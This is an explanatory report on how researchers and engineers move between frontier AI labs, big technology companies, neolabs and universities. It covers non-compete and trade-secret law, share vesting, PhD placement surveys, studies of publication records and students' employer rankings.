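# Talent flows between frontier AI labs, big technology companies and start-ups, and their effect on competitive position

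## How people move between AI employers, and why it matters

Talent flows in artificial intelligence are the movements of researchers and engineers between the organisations that build AI models. The group is small for the technology industry. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Zeki Data, a British firm that compiles career information, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies in August 2026. The true number may be higher because Zeki uses public information, but only some of these people have helped train the strongest models. Companies compete for them with salaries and shares, and sometimes buy a whole start-up to get them. It is unclear whether a company that few of them would otherwise join can use such offers to catch up with its rivals.

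### The employers

A frontier lab trains AI models that are among the strongest available. In late 2026 the leading ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies, while DeepMind belongs to Google. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, also trains its own large models, including Grok.

The big technology companies earn most of their money from something other than AI models: Google and Meta from advertising, Microsoft from software and cloud services, Amazon from retail and cloud services, Apple from devices, and Nvidia from chips. They overlap with the frontier labs. Google owns one outright, and Meta and Microsoft have each set up a "superintelligence" group that recruits from the same pool as the labs.

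People also move to start-ups, especially those journalists call neolabs. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) uses the word for frontier AI companies founded in the past two years, many by people who left OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence. David Silver left DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest first funding round in European history. A neolab can raise large sums while having little to sell. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024 but had released no model by January 2026, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026).

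Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build competitive models, but Kahn and Goldman note that they hire from a different pool of people. They are relevant here mostly because they show that a lab can get close to the frontier without winning the bidding for talent in the US and Britain.

### Ways in and ways out

Graduate hiring, usually from doctoral programmes, is the slowest way to gain people. New graduates know the published methods, but few have worked at the scale of a frontier model. A lateral hire, meaning an experienced person from another employer in the same field, brings that experience on the first day but costs much more.

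A company can also recruit a start-up's staff through a deal with the start-up. In an acqui-hire, it buys the start-up mainly for its staff and often shuts down the product. In a licence-and-hire deal, it licenses the start-up's technology and hires the key people without buying the start-up, as Google did in 2024 when it rehired the founders of the chatbot maker Character.AI. The licence fee gives the start-up's investors a return they would not get from ordinary poaching. The hiring company may also hope for less scrutiny from competition authorities, since the start-up does not change owner.

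Many people who leave an AI employer go to a rival. In June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI, and within a day it lost John Jumper to Anthropic. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Others start companies. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and an employee for 27 years, left with three senior colleagues to launch Discovery Loop. A few return to universities for the freedom to publish, which the labs have been cutting back. Nolan cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. Researchers who return to universities give up computing power, because no university can match a frontier lab's supply of chips.

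The effect of these exits on competitive position depends heavily on where people go. A move to a rival weakens the old employer and strengthens the rival, while a move to a university weakens the old employer without strengthening a competitor.

### Organic recruitment

Organic recruitment means hiring people at the firm's normal pay, without buying their employer. Headcount is a poor measure of it. Suppose two labs each offer $1 million a year to the same ten engineers, and eight choose the first lab. The second lab's organic recruitment is weaker. If it then raises its offer to $3 million and wins six of the ten, its hiring figures look healthy, even though it had to triple its offer to get them.

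So "weak" has to be judged relative to a competitor. One sign is that candidates with offers from both firms at similar pay mostly choose the competitor. Another is a directional flow ratio well below one, meaning that far fewer people move from the competitor to the firm than in the other direction. A third is a lasting need to outbid everyone else for the same person. Each of these signs can mislead. A lopsided flow may only mean that the competitor is growing faster that year and has more jobs to fill. And if a firm pays everyone a great deal, high pay is normal there, which makes it harder to distinguish organic from bought recruitment.

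### What one person takes along

A single engineer's departure from a company of thousands can make the news partly because the engineer may take tacit knowledge to a new employer. People learn this kind of knowledge by doing the work and find it hard to write down.

Engineers who change employers take with them practical knowledge that published papers rarely convey, such as how to respond when a training run goes wrong. During a run, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting a new model until it predicts text well. Engineers watch the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, which should fall steadily but sometimes jumps. They can wait, because many jumps fade by themselves. They can also go back to a copy of the model saved before the jump and skip the data that came next, or make the model learn in smaller steps from then on, which is safer but slower. A bad choice can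 waste days of very expensive computing. If a paper comes out later, it gives the settings that worked in the end but seldom lists the ones that failed, and it cannot give the reader the feel for which jumps are harmless that an engineer gets from sitting through a dozen of them.

The know-how that people bring to a new employer becomes less useful as methods change. Some of it also depends on the old employer's software and on close colleagues, and someone hired alone arrives without either.

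Sometimes, though, colleagues follow. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, joined him at Anthropic soon after he moved. Of the six "cofounders" who joined Silver at Ineffable in September 2026, four had worked at DeepMind, and three of those had built AlphaStar with him, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. Former colleagues can also reunite after working elsewhere. In late August Nolan still listed one of the three, Wojciech Czarnecki, as chief technology officer of another start-up, Fundamental. A count of direct moves would record his arrival as Fundamental's loss and would not show that he had worked with Silver before.

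Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, described people leaving DeepMind as setting up on their own and "bringing some of their friends with them." That may well be right, but colleagues who leave around the same time may also be reacting to the same event. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold paper's original authors during the previous year. Breaking up a team gives its members their own reasons to leave, whether or not a colleague has already left.

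Finally, moves affect people who have not yet moved. Candidates cannot inspect a lab's unreleased work, so they judge the lab partly by who has chosen to work there. Nolan notes that top researchers affect a lab's credibility with later recruits. Investors also look at who joins and leaves. When three members of Thinking Machines' founding team returned to OpenAI in January 2026, an unnamed former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that OpenAI had seen a chance to damage the start-up's fundraising. That is one person's guess about motive, but such departures can hurt fundraising because venture capitalists dislike seeing founders leave.

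### The rules that set the pace

Most of these employers have their headquarters or a large office in California, where a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a competitor after leaving, has no force. *Section 16600* of the California Business and Professions Code (2024) voids any contract that keeps a person out of a lawful profession, trade or business, including non-compete clauses in employment contracts, however narrowly drafted. *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023) extended the rule to contracts signed outside California and made it a civil violation for an employer to try to enforce one. Its wording also covers a contract signed in London, although a British court need not follow a Californian statute. An engineer in San Francisco can therefore resign from one lab and start at another almost at once.

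Lewitt Hackman's *California to Invalidate Out of State Non-Compete Agreements* explains that a person who sells a business or an ownership interest in it can still agree not to compete. This exception matters for acqui-hires because a founder who sells the company may be bound by a non-compete that could not be imposed on a lateral hire. In a licence-and-hire deal the founder doesn't sell the company, so it seems the buyer cannot use a non-compete and must rely on pay instead.

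People move between employers more slowly in Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters. Courts there enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than necessary. Employers also use garden leave, in which employees are paid through their notice period but must stay away from the office and cannot start another job. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) described DeepMind staff, particularly those working on Gemini, whose terms kept them from joining rivals for months, and some senior researchers who faced a full year of paid leave. The article relies on other press reports and former employees, and Google defended its terms as standard. AI changes so fast that a specialist's knowledge becomes outdated during a year away, and the salary doesn't make up for that loss.

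British rules on non-compete clauses may soon loosen. In November 2025 the government set out options ranging from a time limit to a complete ban (Mondaq, *The Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform of non-compete clauses*). The CMA, the competition regulator, favoured a ban below a salary threshold and a limit on length above it. AI researchers would almost certainly earn more than any such threshold, so they would still have to wait before joining a competitor, though for less time. The Prime Minister announced legislation on 9 October 2026, but Crane (2026), in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, found no detail on what it would contain. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects employers to respond with more garden leave. The campaigners behind the change seem to have anticipated this, since they also asked for limits on long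 notice periods (Tech.eu, *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startup and scaleups*, 2026).

An employer that cannot stop people from leaving can still sue over what they take. American trade-secret law nevertheless favours movement. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings*, a judge may forbid the use of a stolen secret but may not forbid someone to take a job. A judge may place conditions on the new job only if there is evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because the person knows valuable things. The law does not let people take copied files to a new employer, but it mostly lets them use their general experience of training runs.

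A lawsuit can slow movement between employers even if it fails, because few engineers want to be a defendant. xAI and Apple have both recently sued OpenAI over its hiring. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to bring confidential material, and pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and issued a final dismissal in June. She held that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Apple's suit, filed in July 2026, is still running. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI "extracted" recruits' knowledge of Apple's confidential work, as quoted in Shultz's *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026). OpenAI countersued in November, saying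 that 400 Apple employees had joined it and that Apple was trying to frighten others out of leaving, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). The figure of 400 is OpenAI's own, and the dispute is about consumer devices more than models.

Vesting, the schedule on which an employee comes to own promised shares, often does more than any of these laws to keep people from leaving. Suppose an engineer joins with $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after eighteen months, she keeps $1.5 million and gives up $2.5 million, which a rival has to make up before its offer leaves her better off. If the shares have tripled in the meantime, the gap is $7.5 million, so a rising share price helps a firm keep its staff even if it grants them nothing more.

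Firms that need people quickly can let their shares vest sooner. Kahn and Goldman report that Google and Meta have offered AI researchers large share packages with accelerated vesting, which some researchers could turn into cash within months. Even vested shares in a private company are harder to sell until the company lists on a stock exchange or arranges a sale. Accelerated vesting makes an offer more attractive at signing but gives the new employee less reason to be there two years later.

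### Three questions

Whether a firm can make up for weak organic recruitment with money is too broad to test as a single question. It can be divided into three questions, each with its own evidence.

Pay records and reported offers provide some evidence on whether money can attract people, and Meta's 2025 hiring campaign is the best-known test. But unlike acceptances, most refusals stay private, so a list of expensive hires is little help in estimating how many people turned down the same offer.

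The natural measure of whether hires stay is two-year retention, the share of people hired in a given period who are still at the firm two years after joining. Someone who joined in the summer of 2025 cannot reach two years before the summer of 2027, so for the most expensive hires, the only retention data so far are early departures. Those who remain may like the work, or may be waiting for shares to vest.

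Firms pay for talent to improve their models, but whether the models do improve as a result is the hardest of the three questions to settle. A new team may need a year or more to produce its own model, and by then much else has changed. The companies that can afford extraordinary pay can also afford extraordinary numbers of chips, while Kahn and Goldman suspect that neolabs with excellent researchers struggle to get enough of them. If a firm's next model is better, it will be hard to separate the effect of the new people from that of the new data centres.

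## Where new graduates go: surveys and publication records

Organic recruitment is easiest to observe among new graduates, few of whom get exceptional offers. The best records cover new PhD graduates of universities in the United States and Canada, and come from the Taulbee Survey, an annual questionnaire for departments that award doctorates in computing.

### How the Taulbee Survey counts AI graduates

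Each autumn the Computing Research Association asks departments about the academic year that has just ended (*Taulbee Survey 2025*), so a figure for 2024 covers people who finished in 2023–24. Departments often don't know where their former students went. In the 2025 survey, American departments could not give the type of employer for 578 of 2,093 new PhDs, according to the association's *Doctoral Programs*. Among the rest, 62% went into industry. The share of all 2,093 who did so could be anywhere from 45%, if none of the 578 did, to 72%, if all of them did.

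The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), charts new AI PhDs by the sector they enter. According to Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada*, the series counts only people who specialised in AI, graduated that year from a computing department that answered the survey, and took a job in industry, academia or government. This leaves out many people whom a frontier lab might hire, such as physicists, mathematicians and anyone who studied in Britain or China.

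The table gives selected years. The counts for industry, academia and all three sectors come from Stanford HAI, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | All three | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 154 | 49% |
| 2013 | 74 | 51 | 7 | 132 | 56% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 4 | 201 | 67% |
| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 4 | 249 | 72% |
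| 2021 | 195 | 84 | 2 | 281 | 69% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 388 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65% |

In 2010 a new AI PhD was about as likely to stay at a university as to join a company. By 2022 more than three in four joined companies, and the number doing so had almost quadrupled.

### A flat number and a falling share

The number of new AI PhDs rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, from 362 to 442, according to Stanford HAI's latest data. Academia took 66 of the 80 extra graduates, industry took 8 and government 6. The number entering industry was nearly flat, at 280 and then 288, so industry's share fell from 77% to 65%. The number entering academia nearly doubled, from 79 to 145, while its share rose from 22% to 33%. Stanford HAI's headline says that the share going to industry "stayed flat" and that all of the growth went to academia, which does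 not match the chart. A passage a few pages later gives the correct percentages for industry but mistakenly says that academia's share nearly doubled.

The chart of percentages gives a different figure for 2024, 62.75%, because it also counts people who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. Dividing 288 by 0.6275 gives a total of 459, so there were about 17 of them. The difference is small, but it can mislead anyone who compares editions. Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) also used a wider base when it put industry's share in 2019 at 65.7%, so that figure is not comparable with the 65% for 2024. Counting only the three sectors, the share in 2019 was 72%.

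The choice of starting year matters even more. In 2022 industry hired 85 more new AI PhDs than the year before, a 44% increase, while academia hired slightly fewer. Any comparison that starts in 2022 therefore makes later years look weak for industry. Between 2021 and 2024 the total grew by 161, with industry accounting for 93 of the increase and academia for 61. Industry's share in 2024 was 65%, modestly below its 69% share for 2016 to 2021 as a whole.

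The numbers are also so small that a single large department that answered in 2024 but not in 2022 could account for all eight of the extra people in industry. The graduates are not a random sample; if they were, the 12-point fall in the share would be too big to be chance. The survey had answers from 182 departments in 2022 but only 157 in 2024, half of those invited. The Computing Research Association warns that changes in who responds may explain part of any apparent trend, since larger and more research-intensive departments may report more consistently.

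### Why more of them stayed at universities

Two other sets of figures can be used to check whether the fall was real. For its latest report, the association followed 63 departments that had answered every year since 2020, which removes the problem of changing respondents. The US government also runs a census of new doctorates, in which the graduates answer for themselves. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) puts the census's response rate above 90%, against an average of 73% for American institutions in the Taulbee Survey. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics publishes the census results for computing in an annual table, *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*. Neither set of figures separates AI from the rest of computing.

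| Industry share of new PhDs | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only, all responding departments (Stanford HAI) | 77.3% | 71.6% | 65.2% | – |
| All computing, same 63 departments (Computing Research Association) | 63.1% | 60.0% | 54.8% | 61.4% |
| All computing, graduates with a job other than a postdoc (NCSES) | 71.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% | – |

The levels differ because each row has a different base, but all three fall by about 8 to 12 points over two years, so the decline to 2024 was probably real. It may have been short, since the share among the 63 departments recovered most of its loss in 2025. Stanford HAI's series stops at 2024, so it is unknown whether the share among AI specialists also recovered.

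The government census gives some idea of the cause. Combining the percentages in NCSES's tables with the number of respondents yields roughly 880 new computing PhDs with an industry job lined up in 2022, and roughly 800 in 2024. The number going to postdocs, which are temporary research posts, rose from about 320 to 440. The number with other academic jobs rose from about 260 to 390, including about 70 more on the tenure track, the route to a permanent professorship. The share still looking for work or further study also rose, from 18.6% to 22.0%.

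Companies hired fewer people and universities hired more, and both changes would lower industry's share. Some of the postdocs may have been waiting for company jobs to come back, though the extra tenure-track hires probably weren't. Little of this seems particular to AI. NCSES reports that industry's share of first jobs has fallen since at least 2022 in every field it tracks. Within computing, the number of AI specialists going to companies held steady, while the number for the whole field fell by about 9%.

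Graduates may also have become less interested in working for companies, for example because the labs now publish less of their research. The surveys can't settle this because they don't record which offers people turned down. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, did survey 254 recent AI PhDs from leading American universities about their career preferences, but its finding that 80% planned to work in the United States combines academia and industry. The recovery in 2025 is some evidence against a lasting change in preferences, since hiring budgets can change within a year more easily than preferences can.

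### Tracing moves through published papers

Graduate surveys record people only once, at the end of a degree. Publication records cover a longer period for researchers who keep publishing, because each paper lists its authors' employers. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, collected 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020 and ordered each author's affiliations by date. They counted a move when someone who had published from a university later published from a company. Most of the 1.2 million names appeared on only one paper, so the main analysis covers researchers they could follow for at least five years.

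They found a growing net flow from universities to companies, particularly from elite universities to Google, Microsoft and Facebook. They also estimated that academics who had not yet moved were more likely to do so in a given year if they worked on deep learning, the family of methods behind today's AI models, or if their papers had more citations. The big technology companies were therefore getting many of the strongest academics in the 2010s.

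This pattern has several possible explanations. Companies may have sought out the best-known people, or deep learning researchers may have needed more data and computing power than a university could offer. People who already preferred to work in companies may also have chosen deep learning because it led to jobs there. Jurowetzki and colleagues say their lack of salary data makes the last two explanations hard to separate.

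They also examined how researchers' citations changed after a move. Movers already had more citations than those who stayed, so a direct comparison would have been distorted by a selection effect, a difference caused by who is in each group. To reduce this problem, they matched each mover with an academic who had stayed and was similar in field, gender, publications and citations, and gave the stayer an imaginary moving date. They then compared how each person's citations changed after the real or imaginary move. Movers gained at first, but the gain shrank the longer they remained in industry.

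Jurowetzki and colleagues take the decline as a sign that knowledge was moving into private hands. That seems plausible, but citations are a poor measure of what the employer gained. A researcher who stops publishing to improve a company's main product loses citations but becomes more valuable to the company. Matching also cannot account for researchers' plans, since someone who moves to a company may already have intended to publish less.

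This method worked best when companies let their researchers publish freely. In the publication record, a person who joins a frontier lab today and publishes nothing for two years looks like someone who has left research. The study is therefore harder to repeat for the years after 2020, when competition for talent became much more expensive.

### Professors who left, and their students

Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied a smaller and more senior group: 221 AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Students at the universities they left went on to found fewer AI start-ups. One likely reason is that these students learned less about the newest methods, which founders of AI companies need to know. It is hard to be sure, because professors leave when companies badly want AI skills, and their students then also get better job offers and have less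 reason to start a company. Either way, the hiring companies may have benefited both from hiring the professors and from facing fewer new competitors a few years later.

Jin presented the work at a Stanford workshop in 2019. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports that he described the departures as growing exponentially since 2010. The 2021 AI Index, which credits both researchers for their help, shows departures falling from 42 in 2018 to 33 in 2019. Of the 33 who left in 2019, 28 had tenure. Carnegie Mellon lost the most professors from 2004 to 2019, but only 16, or about one a year.

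Academia hired 65 new AI PhDs in 2019 and 145 in 2024, which also complicates the idea of a steady drain from universities. But new PhDs do not replace a senior professor who leaves for Google with twenty years of experience, so universities could be gaining junior researchers while losing senior ones.

### Who chooses a start-up

"Industry" in these surveys covers both large companies such as Google and five-person start-ups. To study the choice between the two, Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann followed 2,394 science and engineering PhDs from graduate school into their first industry job in *Can Technology Startups Hire Talented Early Employees?*. They measured ability and asked what kind of employer people wanted before anyone had taken a job. The timing matters because people asked afterwards tend to say they wanted the job they got.

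Roach and Sauermann found that the people most likely to join a start-up were those with high ability who had said beforehand that they wanted to work in one. People who liked the idea of a start-up applied to start-ups, which gave these firms a large pool of applicants, and the firms made offers to the best of them. A simple theory predicts instead that the most able graduates go to established firms, which pay more and have better equipment, and that start-ups get the rest.

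Graduates who joined start-ups earned about 17% less than those who joined established firms, and the gap was widest for the most able. Economists call this a compensating differential, which is the pay that workers give up for a job feature they value or demand for one they dislike. With a 17% gap, a graduate who could earn $200,000 at an established firm accepts $166,000 at a start-up. The established firm can still hire her, but it may have to offer well over $200,000 because she would be giving up a job she would enjoy more.

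That fairly describes the problem facing a firm with weak organic recruitment, though the survey covers all of science and engineering, and AI start-ups today may be different. A neolab that has raised a billion dollars can pay as much as a large company, so joining one may involve no sacrifice. Preferences also involve more than company size. Jurowetzki and colleagues note that companies attract top researchers partly by letting them do basic research and publish it, and cite Roach and Sauermann's earlier work on what they call a "taste for science". A lab that stops its staff from publishing loses some of that appeal and may have to pay more to compensate.

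### Graduates without a doctorate

The Taulbee figures on first jobs leave out the many engineers at AI companies who have no PhD. The most widely quoted numbers on their hiring come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that compiles career histories from public profiles. SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) found that new graduates made up 7% of hires at the 15 largest technology companies and under 6% at start-ups. The large companies had hired 25% fewer new graduates than in 2023 and over 50% fewer than in 2019. Start-ups had hired 11% fewer than in 2023 and over 30% fewer than in 2019.

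SignalFire's updated *State of Talent Report*, published in June 2026, put new-graduate and entry-level hiring about 65% below 2019 levels at large technology companies and about 76% below at early-stage start-ups. The start-up figure was 30% below in the 2025 report, but the difference is not evidence of a sudden collapse, because SignalFire changed both groups. The large companies are now a list of twelve that includes Netflix, Uber and Airbnb, and the start-ups no longer include those that have reached a third main round of funding. The new figure also covers entry-level hiring more broadly. The comparison with 2019 within each report is therefore more reliable than any comparison between the reports.

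The 2026 report also gives total hiring, which helps to explain the drop. Suppose a large company hired 100 people in 2019, including 10 new graduates. With total hiring down 25% and graduate hiring down 65%, it would now hire 75 people, including three or four new graduates. A start-up with the same 2019 numbers would now hire 96 people, including two or three new graduates. Start-ups are therefore hiring almost as many people as before, and slightly more engineers, but very few new graduates.

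Experienced people have taken many of the jobs that might have gone to new graduates. Tech.co's *Study*, an article on the 2025 report, noted that large companies hired 27% more people with two to five years of experience while cutting graduate hiring by a quarter. Burleigh (2026) describes research from Harvard Business School and INSEAD that found that new AI start-ups also preferred experienced staff.

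The timing suggests that AI, which now writes much of the simple code companies once gave to beginners, is only part of the reason they have shifted towards experienced staff. SignalFire's head of research told CIO Dive that the shift began before tools like ChatGPT and then sped up. In 2025 his firm thought that the end of low interest rates, and of the over-hiring that came with them, might matter more than AI. There is still some evidence that AI has an effect. A Stanford report cited by HR Dive found a 13% relative decline in employment among early-career workers in the fields most exposed to it. These findings all concern ordinary software jobs, and frontier labs may not treat promising young graduates the same way.

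### Fewer openings or less interest

The number of graduates a company hires depends on how many offers it makes and how many people accept, so a fall in hiring doesn't necessarily mean the company has become less attractive. Suppose a company makes 1,000 offers one year and 70% of the graduates accept, so it hires 700. Later it makes 500 offers and 80% accept, so it hires 400. Its graduate hiring has dropped by 43% even though it has become more attractive. Firms rarely publish acceptance rates, so outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence.

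Most of those signs suggest that openings fell. Central Washington University's *What 2025 taught us about the labor market* (2026) reported 23 applications per full-time job from the class of 2026, up from 11 from the class of 2023, while technology companies posted 9% fewer jobs than a year earlier. Application counts exaggerate interest, because an anxious student may apply to twice as many jobs without wanting any of them more. But applications per job would not have doubled if students had lost interest in working.

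Interest in computing as a subject seems to be falling. In the departments that the Computing Research Association tracks over time, new computer science enrolments fell in 2025 by 12.9% for bachelor's degrees, 10.3% for master's degrees and 15% for doctorates. In the data from Central Washington University, 70% of computer science students in the class of 2026 were pessimistic about their careers, and nearly 30% said they would have chosen another subject. The loss of interest looks largely like a response to the lack of jobs, although the association says visa problems probably also contributed to the fall in master's enrolment. AI may be an exception. Stanford HAI counts 17% more master's graduates in AI software fields in 2024 than in 2023, but those students chose their courses before the worst of the news about jobs.

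Start-up founders are harder to classify. SignalFire found that 2025 graduates of the top 20 American computer science programmes were 45% less likely than the class of 2022 to get a job at one of the twelve large companies it tracked, and twice as likely to call themselves founders. SignalFire's explanation is that these graduates are starting companies instead of waiting for the job market to recover. It invests in young companies, so it has a reason to favour this explanation. Some graduates no doubt are starting companies, but others may have put "founder" on their profiles to avoid showing a gap in employment. The 45% figure does not measure how many graduates turned the large companies down, since many probably never got an offer.

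### Sectors without names

All the graduate surveys record the sector but seldom the employer, which is their main weakness for judging a particular firm's competitive position. The 288 new AI PhDs who went into industry in 2024 may have joined Anthropic, Meta, a bank or a farm machinery maker. If OpenAI had hired 30 more of them and Amazon 30 fewer, the Taulbee total would have been the same. Founders are also hard to identify, because the surveys classify self-employed people differently. The Taulbee Survey puts them in a separate category, which the AI Index leaves out of its three sectors, while the government census counts them in industry.

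Supervisors can often name the lab that hired a student, but departments usually report less detail. SignalFire's profiles include employers' names, and the firm has used them to compare retention and moves at particular AI labs, but its published figures on graduates group companies together.

New PhDs are also a small part of the workforce that these companies compete for. Even if all 288 had joined the ten companies in Zeki Data's count, they would have increased those companies' research and engineering staff by about 1.4%. The labs also recruit graduates from other countries and subjects, so their actual intake is larger, but a lab that wants to grow quickly has to hire most of its people from other employers.

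## How attractive big technology employers have looked to job seekers since 2015

Employer rankings name companies, which most graduate surveys don't, but they measure opinions rather than job moves. Some are based on where students say they would like to work, and others on what employees think of their current jobs. The share of a company's job offers that candidates accept is the closest measure of organic recruitment, but outsiders mostly learn it through leaks.

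### Why a popular company can still lose candidates

A student can admire many employers but usually joins only one. Suppose 100 students each name five ideal employers, and all of them include company A but prefer some other company. Company A tops the ranking, named by 100% of the students. If every student gets offers from both company A and their favourite, company A hires none of them.

Students also name companies whose products they know. American computer science students in 2021 ranked Nintendo seventh and Nike 26th, well ahead of the software company Oracle. Their answers can also contradict each other. Universum (2017) reported that 74% of the business, engineering and IT students it surveyed around the world would prefer an employer with fewer than 1,000 staff, yet they ranked Google first.

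Employee ratings come from people who know the company, but those people chose to join it, and many who disliked it have already left. A company-wide rating also combines very different jobs. Amazon's reviewers may include warehouse workers, whose opinions are of little use to an AI researcher considering a job there.

A company's acceptance rate depends on what rivals offer and on whom the company selects. If it starts making offers only to the very best candidates, its acceptance rate will probably fall even if job seekers think no less of it, because those candidates have more offers to choose from.

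### Google's shrinking lead among students

The longest-running student rankings come from Universum, a Swedish company that advises employers on recruitment. In its 2015 American survey, students marked which of 230 listed employers they would consider, then picked the five they most wanted to work for, according to the World Economic Forum's *The top 50 companies business students most want to work for* (2015). Universum ranks employers by the share of students who put them among their five. Later surveys kept the five choices and include students in every year of study.

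The table gives each company's rank among computer science students in the United States, with the share who chose it where available. The last column gives Google's rank among engineering students. A dash means the cited coverage gives no rank.

| Year | Google | Apple | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | Google, engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 3 | 2 | – | – | 2 |
| 2018 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
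| 2019 | 1 (47.8%) | 3 (27.2%) | 2 (29.6%) | 4 (21.3%) | 5 (17.3%) | 3 |
| 2020 | 1 (45.9%) | 2 (29.9%) | 3 (28.5%) | 4 (23.5%) | 6 (13.8%) | 4 |
| 2021 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 2022 | 1 (43.7%) | 2 (34.4%) | 3 (29.8%) | 4 (21.0%) | 8 (14.2%) | 7 |
| 2023 | 1 (41.4%) | 2 (30.7%) | 3 (30.2%) | 4 (22.0%) | 14 (7.3%) | below 5 |
| 2024 | 1 (34.2%) | 3 (25.4%) | 2 (29.5%) | 4 (17.9%) | 8 (10.4%) | 9 |

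The 2015 ranks come from Tech.co's *Google Tops List as Most Attractive Employer for Engineering, Computer Science Grads*, and those for 2018 and 2021 from Universum's *The Most Attractive Employers in The United States* (2021). The computer science ranks for the other years come from Business Insider's *From IBM to Nintendo and Microsoft, here are the 40 companies* (2019), Kiersz's *The 30 most attractive US employers for computer science students* (2020), Business Insider's *The 20 companies and agencies computer science students most want* (2022) and Business Insider's *The 15 companies US tech students most want to work for* (2023 and 2024).

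Google came first every year, but the share of computer science students who chose it fell from nearly half in 2019 to about a third in 2024. The five companies' combined appeal was steady from 2019 to 2022, then fell by about 18% over the next two years. Adding up their shares gives the number of these companies the average student named, which was 1.43 in 2019, 1.42 in 2020, 1.43 in 2022, 1.32 in 2023 and 1.17 in 2024.

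Chance alone is unlikely to explain the seven-point fall in Google's share between 2023 and 2024. The survey reached 4,503 computer science students in 2017 and 3,779 in 2021. With a random sample of about 4,000, the share could easily move by two points from one year to the next by chance. However, as with the Taulbee Survey, a change in which universities took part could also have affected the figures.

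Microsoft's share stayed between 28.5% and 30.2% in every year for which the table has a figure, and the company regained second place in 2024 because Apple fell. Nvidia, whose chips train most AI models, rose from 19th place with 5.3% in 2019 to fifth place with 12.5% in 2024.

Between 2023 and 2024, the five companies lost about 14 choices per 100 students, far more than Nvidia gained. The other ten employers in the 2024 top 15 gained almost nothing as a group, because Nvidia and the defence company Lockheed Martin each gained three to four points but Tesla and Netflix together lost about as much. Most of the lost choices must have gone to less popular employers, unless students named fewer than five employers.

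Other evidence suggests that students were looking more widely. IT students were considering more than 50 employers each, according to Universum's *United States' Most Attractive Employers 2024* (2024). Handshake, a job site for students, reported that the class of 2024 was moving some of its applications from technology to fields such as government and manufacturing, as quoted by Business Insider. These students may still have wanted technology jobs but expected to be turned down.

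University surveys show that many graduates still find work, but they are less informative about where graduates wanted to work. The University of Maryland's *UMD Computer Science Graduates Report 95% Job Placement Rate* covers the class of 2025, but a placement rate does not distinguish a graduate who settled for a job at a bank from one who turned Google down to work there. USC Viterbi's *From USC to Big Tech* lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft as the top employers of the University of Southern California's computer science alumni. The list covers all alumni now working at those companies, including those hired when graduate jobs were plentiful, so it would take years to reflect a change in students' preferences.

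### Engineers, business students and other countries

Google's rank among American engineering students fell from second in 2015 to ninth in 2024. Much of the fall came before the industry's layoffs. By 2021 SpaceX, Tesla, NASA, Lockheed Martin and Boeing filled the top five places, while Google was sixth, Apple seventh, Microsoft eighth, Amazon tenth and Facebook 93rd. Apple moved ahead of Google the next year, according to Apple World Today's *Apple second among 'most attractive' business and computer science employers*. In 2023 the same five employers held the top places in a different order, according to Times Higher Education's *The Top 24 Companies (And 1 Agency) That B-School Students Most Want*. Most of these students have trained to build physical things, so their preference for aerospace and car employers is weak evidence of Google's appeal as a place to write software.

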